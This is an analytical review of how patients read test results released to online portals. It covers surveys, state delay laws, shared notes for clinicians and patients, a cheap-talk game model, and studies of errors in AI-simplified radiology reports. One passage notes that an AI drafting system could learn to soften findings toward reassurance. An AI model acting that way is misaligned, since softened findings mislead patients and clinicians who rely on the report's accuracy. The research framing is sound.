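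Richwine has the best national figures. In 2024, 57.6% of adults with recent test results had seen one in a portal before hearing from their clinician. Of these, 34% said they understood "very well" what the results showed and meant for their care, and 32% said "well". The rest answered "fairly well" or "poorly". So roughly one in five of all adults with recent results saw some before hearing from a clinician and, by their own account, did not understand them well.

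Richwine contrasts this 66% with the 89% who found information in their portal easy to understand in general. The scoring exaggerates the gap, because it counted "somewhat easy" as a success on the general question but "fairly well" as a failure on the question about test results.

Among the people most at ease with digital tools, 77% understood their results well, compared with 53% of those least at ease. Formal education made no significant difference to understanding, which fits the phrase surveys. But Richwine also found that only 31% of people who had not finished high school saw their results before hearing from a clinician, compared with 71% of college graduates. The less educated people who did look first may have been unusually confident.

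All of these are patients' judgements of their own understanding. A patient who takes "positive nodes" as good news would presumably report having understood. Bell and colleagues avoided this problem by checking patients' descriptions of their genetic test results against the laboratory's reports. About nine in ten patients described the result correctly, whether they had first seen it in the portal or heard it from a provider.

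The exception was the 17 patients with a variant of uncertain significance, a genetic change whose effect on disease nobody yet knows. Seven of them reported a negative result. Some may have been repeating a counsellor's advice to treat the variant as if it were negative, so they may not have misread the report. Counselling also complicates the comparison between the two groups, because 43 of the 61 patients who saw their result in the portal first had talked to a counsellor before they took the survey. Bell and colleagues therefore cannot tell how well patients understood the report on its own.

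*Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026), the broadest review of laboratory results, covers 39 studies, 25 of them American. Patients often struggled to judge whether a borderline value mattered and when they needed to follow it up. The review leaves out imaging and genetic tests. Patients probably find radiology reports no easier, because a blood count comes with a normal range, while a radiology report consists of sentences they have to interpret.

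### Messages, visits and later care

Clinicians say immediate release has given them more work. Pollock and colleagues cite a study of 249 clinicians who order scans, 83.8% of whom reported more calls from patients after their hospital stopped delaying reports. An earlier study by Steitz and others found that after the rule took effect, patients sent roughly twice as many messages within six hours of viewing a result.

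Counting messages over six hours can overstate the extra work. Under the old system, a patient might have asked the same question when the doctor phoned, and nobody would have recorded a message. Patients were also writing to their doctors more often for other reasons during these years. But Lustria and colleagues report that both messages and follow-up visits increased, so patients are probably not just asking the same questions at a different time.

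In the Vanderbilt logs, patients who had refreshed the portal while waiting sent a message within a day of reading 21.1% of results, compared with 13.8% for patients who had not. Those who had refreshed sent messages more often after routine results (22.0%) than after highly sensitive ones (12.9%). Steitz and colleagues suggest that patients' habits and attitudes may matter more than the type of test. They also point out that many routine results are numbers with little explanation, and that a reassuring result from a sensitive test may leave patients with no questions.

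Confusion about terms probably doesn't cause most of the messages, because messages barely fell when a health system began explaining the terms. *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients* covers 829,902 results that patients read in 2024. After the health system began to show results with general explanations written for patients, messages fell by 15 a week, while patients were reading about 16,000 results a week. General explanations don't tell a patient what her own result means for her treatment, or whether her doctor has seen it. Lustria and colleagues found that patients often get in touch to confirm these things.

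More contact is not necessarily bad. Robert Turer, an emergency physician who co-wrote the 2023 survey, told ONC that health care often fails to follow through, and that patients who see their results can raise concerns earlier. In *Direct Release of Test Results to Patients Increases Patient Engagement*, Pillemer, Anhang Price and colleagues (2016) had already found that patients in one large health system used more health care when they could see results directly.

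None of the four surveys tracked whether the additional care improved anyone's treatment. There is still little evidence on whether immediate release catches missed findings, or whether it fills clinics with needless visits.

### Does wanting a result mean that the text serves the patient?

Patients want immediate access for reasons unrelated to how well the report is written. Waiting is unpleasant, most results are reassuring, and patients who have read their results can prepare questions. Steitz and colleagues asked patients whether they preferred to get a result now or later, but not whether they would prefer a clearer report.

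Bell and colleagues came closer to doing so. Before the test, 113 of their 153 patients chose immediate release and 40 chose to hear from a provider first. Afterwards, the researchers asked the patients how they would like to learn future genetic test results. All 40 would again involve a provider. Only 20 of the 113 would again want the result in the portal without a provider's review or explanation.

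The patients had more options the second time, so their answers may not show widespread regret. Many counsellors had originally offered either a bare result in the portal or a phone call. The survey added a portal result with a message from the provider, and 51 of the 113 picked that. Another 36 preferred a call. Many of these patients seem to have wanted the portal's convenience together with an explanation.

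The numbers are small, and only one in nine people invited took part. Because counsellors tried to call everyone, 52 of the 113 heard from a provider first despite choosing immediate release. But the 61 patients who saw their result in the portal first gave similar answers, and 13 of them would do it again without a provider's review.

One patient described panicking when the portal showed a "positive" result. The test had found a variant in a gene called APC, but it was negative for the patient's main concern, Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of several cancers. The patient wanted the results divided up so that the negative finding for Lynch was obvious straight away, a change to the text that would not have delayed its release.

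The 95.7% figure is good evidence against withholding reports, particularly because people with abnormal results gave nearly the same answer. But the figure is only about timing, so it doesn't justify a hospital leaving the wording of its reports alone, or a company doing so when its AI tool drafts reports that patients will open.

Some of the researchers have a stake in open access. Richwine works at ONC, the office that wrote the information blocking rule, and DesRoches and Salmi, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, campaign for open records. These ties may help explain why the surveys cover whether patients want access more than whether they understood what they read, but they are no reason to doubt the counts.

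### The case for delaying sensitive results

Doctors who favour a delay argue that a conversation has advantages over a report. In *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management*, several doctors said that patients become unduly anxious when they see results before anyone has interpreted them. They preferred to discuss complicated scans by phone, and one described asking patients to explain the result back to check that they had understood. David Gerber, an oncologist who supported a delay in Texas, argued for "the right information, rather than just the fastest information", according to HIPAA Journal. He estimated that as many as three in four patients saw pathology results before the doctor who had ordered the test.

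Several states have acted on this argument. Since 2022, Kentucky has required a 72-hour delay for reports reasonably likely to show cancer and for tests that could reveal a genetic marker, according to The Sequoia Project's *An act relating to the disclosure of laboratory test results*. The provider can release them sooner. California also allows a pause, and the American Medical Association has drafted a model bill for other states, according to the association's *States move to give patients more control over test results*.

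A Texas law in force since September 2025 forbids electronic release of such results before the third day after they are final. The law restricts only electronic disclosure, so a doctor can still phone the patient at any time. Such delays do not breach the federal rule, which exempts whatever another law requires. Reed Smith's *The rise and withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception* warns providers that this exemption ends when the state's waiting period does.

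The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Releasing Health-Care Test Results to Patients* (2026) would have gone further, delaying for three business days any pathology or radiology report ordered to diagnose or monitor cancer. It would have covered all of Salmi's follow-up scans had she been treated in Colorado. The original bill let patients ask for a particular result without delay. The version the Senate passed in April dropped this and let only the clinician release a result early, although the American Medical Association describes such laws as giving patients more control. A House committee shelved the bill in May, according to FastDemocracy's *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care* (2026).

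A blanket delay makes many people wait for the sake of a few. Suresh and colleagues' findings suggest, as a rough estimate, that about 7% of patients with a test that could diagnose cancer become more anxious after looking, based on a rate of 4.6% for patients in general and an odds ratio of 1.55. The other 93% would wait up to three days longer, and many patients find waiting the worst part. Some of the 7% would have been just as upset by a phone call, because the news was bad. Of all the patients in the study whose anxiety rose, 79.5% still planned to look immediately next time.

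The link with cancer tests does give some support to a narrow law, but legislators tend to use wider categories. In the study, 89.2% of patients had at least one test that Vanderbilt classed as sensitive, and these sensitive tests as a whole had no significant link with increased anxiety.

A delay also leaves the report unchanged. It gives the doctor time to call, and a good call would help with nearly every kind of misreading because the patient could ask questions. But if the doctor is away or forgets, the patient opens the same report three days later, still with nobody to explain it. The benefit therefore depends on how often doctors call within the three days. Texas could measure this by comparing the time to first contact before and after September 2025.

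### Letting patients choose the timing

Patients differ, which suggests asking each of them whether they want to receive results before their clinician can discuss them, but few clinics seem to do so. In Richwine's survey, 28% of patients said they had been given this choice, 53% said they had not, and 19% did not know. People with a recent cancer diagnosis were no more likely to have had the choice, although the state laws are meant to protect these patients.

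The law is one obstacle to delaying results for patients who prefer to wait. In August 2024 the federal health department proposed an exception to the information blocking rule that would have protected providers who delay results for this reason. In December 2025 ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* withdrew the proposal along with the package's other unfinished parts. The American College of Radiology responded in February 2026 by urging the department to adopt the exception. Existing federal guidance does allow a provider to honour a patient's request for a delay, but Reed Smith notes that guidance lacks the legal force of a regulation.

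Software is another obstacle. Richwine reports, from experience rather than survey data, that most record systems cannot hold back a particular test at a patient's request without custom configuration. The University of Pennsylvania built such an option for genetic tests. Counsellors there had to choose immediate or manual release whenever they ordered one through the record system, and the hospital removed the default so that nobody could skip the question. Bell and colleagues say the question was easy to add to the conversation before the test.

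Patients who can delay the release of their test results mostly choose a short delay or none. In *Patients' choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results*, Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues (2023) studied real decisions instead of opinions by having patients at a Dutch hospital register their choices on its portal. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a review that found nine studies on timing, reports that portal users usually chose immediate release or a delay of one day. Those who changed their minds tended to shorten the delay. Some patients, including some with cancer, would have preferred to wait because they became anxious between reading a result and discussing it.

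The Pennsylvania patients appear to have moved in the opposite direction, but many of them asked for an explanation with the result, which a timing setting cannot provide. It can only delay the report so that the patient doesn't have to read it alone.

### A five-step talk when the test is ordered

Ross and colleagues propose to prepare the patient before there is a result. They borrow the idea from paediatrics, where doctors tell parents what to expect in the next months of a child's development. When ordering a test, the clinician would:

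1. tell the patient that she may see the result before anyone can contact her;
2. explain that she can look immediately or wait for the call;
3. name a trustworthy source to read, such as MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's website for patients;
4. describe the best and worst cases, and how the clinic would contact her in each;
5. ask what questions she has.

The talk can be one sentence for a routine cholesterol check, but a biopsy or a complex scan needs all five steps. Ross and colleagues also want portals to send different notices for new results and for messages from the care team, so that patients who prefer to wait can ignore the result notices.

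The proposal is based on a distinction between two kinds of distress. One comes from serious news, and the talk cannot remove it. The other comes from not knowing what a phrase means or when somebody will call, and Ross and colleagues think it is avoidable. If Salmi's oncologist had told her that a suspicious scan would mean a call by the next afternoon, the report would still have frightened her, but she would have known how long she had to wait for an explanation.

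The talk is better suited to questions about contact than to questions about what results mean. A general website like MedlinePlus can explain what an MRI scan is, but it cannot tell Salmi how likely it is that her tumour is growing when her report says "suspicious". Clinicians also cannot prepare patients for everything a report might contain. A patient who has heard the best and worst cases for her back pain may still read about a kidney cyst that nobody mentioned.

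Discouragingly, patients in the 2023 survey who had received counselling before their tests were not significantly less worried after viewing their results (pooled odds ratio 0.70, 99% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.59). Ross and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that survey, reply that it measured existing practice with a vague yes-or-no question, which could cover anything from a thorough conversation to a passing remark.

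The wording of the question supports them. The survey asked whether a nurse or doctor had explained the reason for the test, and a clinician can do that without mentioning the portal or saying who will call. Because 92.3% of patients answered yes, fewer than 500 people were left for comparison. The confidence interval includes both a large benefit and a moderate harm, and at two of the four centres counselling was associated with less worry. The survey is therefore weak evidence against counselling in general and almost no evidence about this particular talk.

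It provides no evidence for the talk either, and nobody has yet tested the five steps. A clinician who promises a call and then doesn't make it may leave the patient more worried than one who promised nothing, and hearing the worst case could make the wait harder for a patient who would not have thought of it. DesRoches told ONC that she was hearing from many places about a simpler version, in which the patient gets a portal message when the test is ordered, saying that they may see the result first but will still get a call. This takes less of the clinician's time but doesn't give the patient a chance to ask what the worst case is.

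Ross and colleagues say a study should measure patients' anxiety while they wait, the time from release to the clinician's first contact, and the number of messages patients send. All three could improve while patients go on misreading their reports. A trial would also need to ask patients what they think the report says and check their answers against it, as Bell and colleagues did with genetic results. Preferably, it would ask them before anyone has called to explain the report.

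## Writing one text for both experts and lay readers

The most direct way to improve a report's wording is to write a single text that serves both the expert and the lay reader. Delaying the report or preparing the patient for it does not change the wording. With a single text, the hospital has only one document to check, and the patient and her doctor can discuss the same sentences. Whether this is a good solution depends largely on what the expert loses.

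Clinicians have been trying to write for both experts and lay readers, mostly without a plan, since patients gained access to their visit notes. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* (Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of how the notes changed. Only eight analysed the notes themselves. The rest relied on reports from clinicians, patients and others, and clinicians sometimes report changes that do not show up in the notes.

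### Measured changes in the notes

*Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* (Rahimian, Warner and colleagues, 2021) compared 143,888 notes and letters that 60 cancer and blood specialists at a Boston hospital wrote before and after patients there gained access to their notes in November 2013. Progress notes, which record follow-up visits, grew by about five sentences, from an average of 6,174 characters to 6,648. Their average readability grade fell from 11.50 to 11.33. The sample was large enough to detect this drop of about a sixth of a school year, but a patient would hardly notice it.

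Letters to other doctors did not change in length or readability, although patients could open those too. The specialists may have adjusted only the notes they expected patients to read. The unchanged letters also make it less likely that everyone's writing had gradually changed over the period, though the study had no comparison hospital.

Notes became harder to read in two of the review's three studies of reading ease. Clinicians often say that they now avoid abbreviations, but one of these two studies found no change in the use of abbreviations and the other found an increase, although the rate stayed low, at about 3%.

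According to the review, Rahimian's group also found that after patients gained access, oncologists used "concerning for", "distress" and "follow-up" less often and "improving" more often. Doctors use "concerning for" to introduce a suspicion, as in "concerning for recurrence". The oncologists may have been leaving suspicions out, but they may also have worded them differently or had better news to record, and word counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

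The clearest measured improvement is in tone. In *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025), raters scored 876 notes by 10 clinicians at three psychiatric outpatient clinics in Germany on a scale from 1 (feature absent) to 3 (present). After open notes were introduced, the average score for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21 and for stigmatising language from 1.32 to 1.10, while the score for comprehensible language rose from 2.47 to 2.73.

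However, these clinicians did not have to write one text for both readers. They wrote their usual note in the clinic's internal system, then copied it to a patient portal, adapting it if they wished. The researchers took the "before" notes from the internal system and the "after" notes from the portal. The ratings are good evidence that clinicians can write more respectfully for patients, but weak evidence about what would be lost in a shared note, because colleagues still had the internal version.

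### Changes that clinicians report

Surveys of clinicians are more concerning. The largest, *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients*, by DesRoches and others, covers three US health systems and had a response rate of 27%. *Attitudes and Experiences of Clinicians After Mandated Implementation of Open Notes* covers staff at the University of Kansas Hospital after the information blocking rule took effect. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* collects earlier surveys from Sweden and the United States.

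| Clinicians surveyed | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians at three US health systems | Changed how they write differential diagnoses | 23% |
| Physicians at three US health systems | Changed their use of jargon or abbreviations | 18% |
| Physicians at three US health systems | Think their notes are now less valuable to other clinicians | 22% |
| Staff at the University of Kansas Hospital | Changed how they write in the record | 53% |
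| Mental health clinicians in Sweden | Write less candid notes | 22% |
| Oncologists in Sweden | Write less candid notes | 67% |
| Mental health clinicians in the US | Write fewer details | 69% |

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and the next doctor may use it to decide what to test for. Blease and colleagues, who summarise the survey of the three health systems, say it is unclear how the 23% changed their lists. Some may have explained them better. But in interviews that Meier-Diedrich and colleagues reviewed, clinicians described leaving out tentative diagnoses, especially of serious illness, and gut feelings that might have helped a colleague. Some kept private "shadow records" instead.

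Across the studies in the review, between 15% and 52% of clinicians said they had become less candid. The figure for the Swedish oncologists was higher, at 67%, but that represents only 43 people.

Clinicians tend to expect patient access to harm their notes more than they later report. In *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care*, one general practitioner expected to have to "deliberately decrease the quality of my consultation notes" to make them friendlier to patients. Two studies in the review found that more clinicians expected to become less candid than actually did. At the Kansas hospital, 83% of attending (senior) physicians said their notes were as valuable to other clinicians as before.

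But the writer of a note is not the best judge of what a colleague will find missing from it. All ten clinicians in the German interviews said that the content of their notes had stayed the same, at least in part. Yet three of them deliberately left things out of the patient's version, including personal impressions and concerns about suicidality. One psychologist omitted worries that might point to a coming crisis, which a colleague on call would need to know about. Clinicians at these clinics could still put the warning in the internal note. A clinician with a single shared note has to either let the patient read the warning or withhold it from the colleague as well.

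### Implied diagnoses in radiology reports

Radiologists could soften their reports in a similar way. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) worry that a radiologist who expects the patient to read the report may imply cancer instead of naming it, for example by recommending referral to a multidisciplinary team meeting, where specialists discuss difficult cases. They also think a radiologist might omit minor findings to avoid questions from patients, even if those findings could matter later.

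An oncologist would probably understand the hint. A family doctor who sees few such reports might take it for a routine suggestion and send the referral without marking it urgent. The patient may not understand it at all, or may search for the phrase and learn from a website that she could have cancer, in which case the softened wording would not have spared her any distress.

Hedging was common in radiology long before patients could read the reports. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists several reasons for it, including real uncertainty, fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften the impact of a finding. Patient access strengthens the last reason. Readers cannot tell whether a radiologist who writes "cannot exclude malignancy" is unsure or is trying to soften the news, so hedging out of kindness makes hedges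 that express real uncertainty less informative.

Alabed and colleagues raise this concern but give no figure for how often it happens. To measure it, researchers could ask radiologists to report on the same images twice, once for a doctor alone and once for a doctor and patient, and to record privately how likely they thought cancer was. Other doctors, each shown only one of the two reports, would then estimate the probability of cancer. If estimates based on the shared reports were further from the radiologists' own, softening the wording would have lost information.

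### A model of one message with two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives a simple economic model of how a second audience affects honesty. A speaker knows which of two things is true and sends a message to two listeners, each of whom then chooses what to do. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and nobody can verify it. The listeners know what the speaker wants, so they believe a message only if the speaker has no reason to lie.

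In a medical version with invented numbers, a radiologist knows whether a tumour is growing or stable. The radiologist gains 3 points if the oncologist believes the truth, because the right treatment follows. The radiologist also dislikes alarming the patient, and so gains 1 point if the patient believes the tumour is stable, whether or not it is. The table shows the total points for telling the truth and for lying. In the last row, the radiologist gains 5 points instead of 1 when the patient believes the tumour is stable.

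| Who reads the report | Tumour growing: truth / lie | Tumour stable: truth / lie | Can the readers believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist only | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | Yes |
| Patient only | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | No |
| Both, calm patient worth 1 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 0 | Yes |
| Both, calm patient worth 5 | 3 / 5 | 8 / 0 | No |

If only the patient reads the report, the radiologist writes "stable" whether or not the tumour is growing. The patient knows this, and so learns nothing from the word. If the oncologist also reads the report, the radiologist would gain 1 point but lose 3 by lying about a growing tumour, so the radiologist tells the truth and the patient can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline, because one listener keeps the speaker honest with the other.

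Raising the value of a calm patient to 5 points reverses the result. The radiologist now gains more from the patient's calm than from the right treatment, and would write "stable" even if the tumour were growing. The oncologist can no longer rely on the report, although the same radiologist would have told the oncologist the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. One of their own examples is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

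Let *v* be the speaker's gain when one listener believes the truth instead of the falsehood, and let *w* be the speaker's gain when the other listener does. Each can differ between the two states of the world. Honest communication with one listener in private requires that *v* (or *w*) is not negative in either state. In public it requires only that *v* + *w* is not negative in either state. A speaker can therefore be credible in public without being credible to either listener alone. For instance, a company wants bond-rating agencies to think that it is doing well and its union to think that it is doing badly. These incentives to mislead offset each other, so a public statement may be more believable than a private one.

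With three possible states, the speaker can also reveal one and leave the other two indistinguishable. Alabed and colleagues fear something close to this. A radiologist might report a normal scan clearly but word a referral the same way for a probable cancer as for an odd shadow that is probably harmless. The expert would learn that something was wrong but not how bad it was.

Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* describes a laboratory experiment on games in which a speaker may address more than one audience. Adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first. Speakers also passed on more information in games where the theory allowed honest communication.

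### Assumptions that fail for a cooperative writer

The trouble in this model arises only when the speaker wants to mislead someone. If the speaker would be honest with each listener in private, neither *v* nor *w* is ever negative, and the speaker will also be honest in public. So if a writer wants both the oncologist and the patient to know the truth, addressing them in the same report gives the writer no reason to deceive either of them.

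Being cooperative in this sense takes more than good intentions. The radiologist in the example might want to keep the patient calm out of kindness, and the German clinicians who left out their worries were mostly trying to protect patients. An AI system that drafts reports could acquire the same bias toward reassurance, even though it doesn't have to take calls from frightened patients. A hospital might instruct it to avoid alarming people, or its developers might train it on ratings that reward a reassuring tone.

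Reports are also easier to check than cheap talk. The survey of neuroradiologists' colleagues found that many specialists look at the images themselves, and a later scan or biopsy may expose a false statement. The radiologist signs the report and can suffer for a serious mistake. Reputation, which Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out, gives a real writer another reason to be truthful.

Farrell and Gibbons's model also assumes that both listeners understand the message perfectly and without effort. But patients often misunderstand an honest report, and an explanation that helps them takes up the expert's time. The model can account for softening and omission but not for jargon or length, which are the main problems a cooperative writer faces.

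### Evidence against a trade-off

Blease and colleagues suspect that one note may be unable to meet the needs of both clinicians and patients, because more detail for one group always means less understanding for the other. The best evidence against a general trade-off comes from law. *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2023) reports two experiments with American lawyers that compared contract passages in traditional legal style with plainer passages of the same meaning.

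In one experiment, lawyers understood and remembered the plain passages better, just as lay readers did. In the other, they judged plain contracts to be as enforceable as traditional ones. They also preferred the overall quality and style of the plain contracts and thought clients would be more likely to sign them. The authors conclude that lawyers write in legalese out of convenience and tradition, not because they prefer it.

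Much of the difficulty of legalese comes from long clauses in the middle of sentences and from rare words with common equivalents. A writer can fix both without changing the meaning. Radiology reports usually have short sentences, but they use technical terms such as "FLAIR hyperintensity", which has no everyday equivalent that would tell an oncologist as much. The contract experiments are therefore strong evidence that experts do not need convoluted sentences, but weaker evidence that they can do without technical terms.

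A note that patients can follow may also help the expert, because patients notice mistakes. Physicians Practice's *8 ways to write notes your patients will actually read* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 30,000 patients in which one in five of those who had read a visit note reported an error. About 40% of the patients who reported an error considered it serious. Common errors concerned diagnoses, medical history and medication lists. These are the patients' own judgements, and some will have mistaken a correct statement for an error. But patients usually know best which tablets they take, and correcting the medication list also helps the next doctor who treats them.

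Patients can only check what the clinician has written down. For *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes*, Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven women with breast cancer, who read their notes partly to see whether the clinician had understood them. One wanted insight into "what the doctor's take was on it". A clinician who removes every tentative opinion leaves out something that both this patient and the next doctor were looking for.

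The same study gives a rough idea of how much the original wording can matter to lay readers. Mannhardt and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online what the patient in each note had to do next. Without AI help, people scored 0.62 out of 1 on notes that a clinician had made up for the study and 0.45 on real patient notes. There were only four made-up notes, and they may have described easier cases, so the difference doesn't reliably measure the effect of better writing. Nobody tested whether the made-up notes would have served an oncologist as well as the real ones.

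### Experts and patients rating the same answers

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Experts and patients rated the same answers to medical questions from 1 to 5. Some answers came from US government health websites and others from doctors on an online consultation service. AI models also wrote their own answers and rewrote the doctors' answers in simpler language, with instructions to keep the meaning identical. The table gives the scores for the originals and for two of the rewriting models, both now old.

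| Source and version | Accuracy (experts) | Precision (experts) | Ease of understanding (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health websites, original | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.10 |
| Health websites, Mixtral rewrite | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Health websites, GPT-5 rewrite | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.40 |
| Consultations, original | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.70 |
| Consultations, Mixtral rewrite | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.85 |
| Consultations, GPT-5 rewrite | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.98 |

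The expert scores are weak evidence that the rewriting that helped patients made the answers worse for experts. The trade-off seems worst in the consultations, where rewriting lowered the accuracy score by two points and the patients had little left to gain. But the doctors' answers received a perfect 5.00 for accuracy, style and precision in both sets, with a standard deviation of zero. Real raters seldom agree so completely, and these experts disagreed widely about the AI versions.

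The doctors' perfect score may have been a fixed reference rather than a result. The experts' questionnaire, as Barone and colleagues reproduce it, is for rating a "model-generated-answer" and does not mention doctors' answers. Barone and colleagues also call the expert assessment "simulated" in one place and describe it as the work of a human panel elsewhere. Either way, no model could have surpassed the doctors, because 5 out of 5 was the highest possible score.

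The panel also seems to have been very small. Several rewrites of the consultations have a mean accuracy of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 2.83, which on a five-point scale is possible only with two ratings, a 1 and a 5. One precision score has a mean of 4.00 and the same standard deviation. No set of ratings between 1 and 5 can produce that result, so the table contains at least one error.

This study is also limited as evidence about shared texts because its websites and consultations were already addressed to the public or a patient. The experts judged how well someone had explained medicine to a lay reader, and never had to make their own decisions from the text. The patients' ratings are more informative, and suggest that people find some expert-approved explanations very hard to follow. To find out what oncologists lose with a shared text, researchers would have to give them both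 versions of a report like Salmi's and compare the treatments they choose.

### Free changes and costly ones

Until somebody does that, a writer can ask whether an expert could reconstruct the original statement from the new one. Many improvements pass this test. A doctor who reads "shortness of breath" learns everything that "SOB" would convey. "The patient reports no chest pain" means the same as "the patient denies chest pain", without suggesting that the patient might be lying. Breaking up a tangled sentence also loses no information, and the lawyers' results suggest that it helps experts.

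Some of these changes add information. One German psychiatrist would normally have written only "Dose increased", but named the drug and the new dose when writing for patients. A colleague also learns more from "stopped taking the tablets in March because they made him dizzy" than from "non-compliant". The clinician has to write the replacement, because just deleting "non-compliant" removes both the insult and the fact that the patient is not taking the drug.

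Other changes fail the test, even when well meant. An expert cannot recover a suspected diagnosis that the clinician left out, or tell from a recommended referral that the radiologist thought cancer likely. Replacing "enhancing nodular FLAIR hyperintensity" with "a bright spot" omits the abnormality's shape and its reaction to the contrast dye. An AI system that edits a report for both readers should therefore keep every finding, every suspicion and the stated degree of certainty, and add plain words beside technical terms instead of replacing them.

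Salmi's report could have said that there was a new lump at the front of the surgical cavity, followed by the technical description. If the radiologist thought the tumour was probably growing, the report could have said that too. Her oncologist would have taken a few seconds longer to read it and gained a clearer estimate. Explaining the treatment options, or how often such lumps turn out to be harmless, would have taken several paragraphs. The paper on diagnostic confidence cites a Canadian survey of 200 clinicians, who most admired clarity and brevity in radiology reports. A single text has room for a few plain words beside each finding, but the oncologist has to read past every longer explanation meant for the patient.

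## Giving lay readers a separate version written by AI

A hospital can avoid this competition for space by leaving the expert's report alone and giving the patient a separate, simplified version of it. Salmi's oncologist would keep the terse wording, and Salmi could read a full page about the new lump and how sure the radiologist was. When researchers tested simplified versions written by language models, lay readers found them much clearer than the originals, but it is less certain how much more they understood. The hospital also ends up with two accounts of the same scan, which may disagree.

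### From the report to the patient

Once the specialist text is finished, the hospital's software or the patient passes it to a language model with an instruction to write a version for lay readers. A clinician may check this version before the patient sees it, but a patient who uses her own chatbot reads it without that check.

Studies have given AI quite different instructions for simplifying medical reports. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, researchers in Milan gave GPT-4 ten reports, each with the request "This is a medical report. Could you simplify it using 50 words?" In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for language that an 11- or 12-year-old could read, and told it to keep every clinically relevant detail and invent nothing.

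At a heart hospital in Xiamen, China, Sun, Huang and colleagues (*Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, 2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the patient's medical history, diagnosis and earlier heart ultrasound report, as well as the findings of the latest one. The model explained the main findings, compared them with the earlier scan, described the abnormalities in plain language and answered questions the patient was likely to have. Patients with heart failure often want to know above all whether their heart has improved, which a model cannot determine from a single report.

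The portal can then show the simplified version beside the original or instead of it. Alabed and colleagues summarise studies in which patients wanted both, so that they could compare them and get a second opinion. A US hospital that showed only the simplified version would still have to provide the original to a patient who asked for it.

### Meaning lost, added or made too certain

Rewriting a report for lay readers can change its meaning. Salmi's report described a new lump as "suspicious for tumor progression". A model might turn this into "There is a small new spot where you had surgery", which is true but leaves out the suspicion. It might write that the lump could explain her headaches, although the report mentions no headaches. Or it might write "Your tumour has started to grow again", which turns a suspicion into a fact.

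A short word limit makes omissions more likely. Before patients saw the 50-word breast imaging summaries, 20 physicians assessed them in a total of 200 evaluations. They found no major errors, such as naming the wrong breast, but they called the summary potentially misleading in 10.5% of evaluations and only slightly or moderately correct in 28%. They preferred the original for themselves in 74% of evaluations and thought the summary was better for patients in 81%. These preferences are a good argument for having two texts, though the physicians knew which one the AI had written.

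Additions can be harder to spot. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite a fictional brain scan report that described a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain, and several minor findings. Two experienced radiologists checked the rewrite for omissions and additions before anyone else read it. The researchers later acknowledged that it still contained three statements the original did not support. The rewrite attributed the patient's headache to the meningioma, described the brain's blood supply as normal because the arteries looked unremarkable, and attributed a thickened sinus lining to mild chronic inflammation.

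All three statements are plausible, and the reasons they give make the report easier to follow. But a patient who believes the tumour causes her headaches may press for an operation or stop looking for another cause.

Such additions are hard to avoid because specialist reports seldom cover what happens next. The model can leave the gap or fill it from general medical knowledge. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that models do this less reliably than they restate the report's data, even when they have the patient's history. Two clinicians scored 60 of the rewritten heart reports, giving an average of 4.82 out of 5 for the accuracy of the data and 3.92 for the recommendations. One rewrite wrongly indicated that the patient needed a pacemaker, which the model had inferred from a single abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction.

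Smaller models have more basic problems too. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes an evaluation at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. Accessibility experts wrote three plain versions of each of 50 medical reports, and researchers used these to train and test four families of models. All four removed details that patients needed, invented or altered facts, and produced fragmented or disjointed sentences. The models had at most seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading commercial models, which seldom write incoherently. A hospital may still prefer a small model because it can run one on its own computers without sending records to an outside company.

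### How often the rewrites contain errors

The broadest estimate comes from Alabed and colleagues' February 2026 meta-analysis of 38 studies, which covered 12,922 simplified radiology reports. In the 13 studies that could be pooled, 7.2% of the rewrites contained an error (inaccurate, missing or invented information). Clinically significant errors occurred in 0.9%. At that rate, a hospital that released 100,000 simplified reports a year would send out about 900 with a clinically significant error.

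Neither figure is very firm. The 13 studies found 353 faulty rewrites among 7,774, or 4.5%. The pooled figure is higher because the statistical method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would. The 0.9% matters more to patients but comes from only two studies, with 38 faulty rewrites among 4,037.

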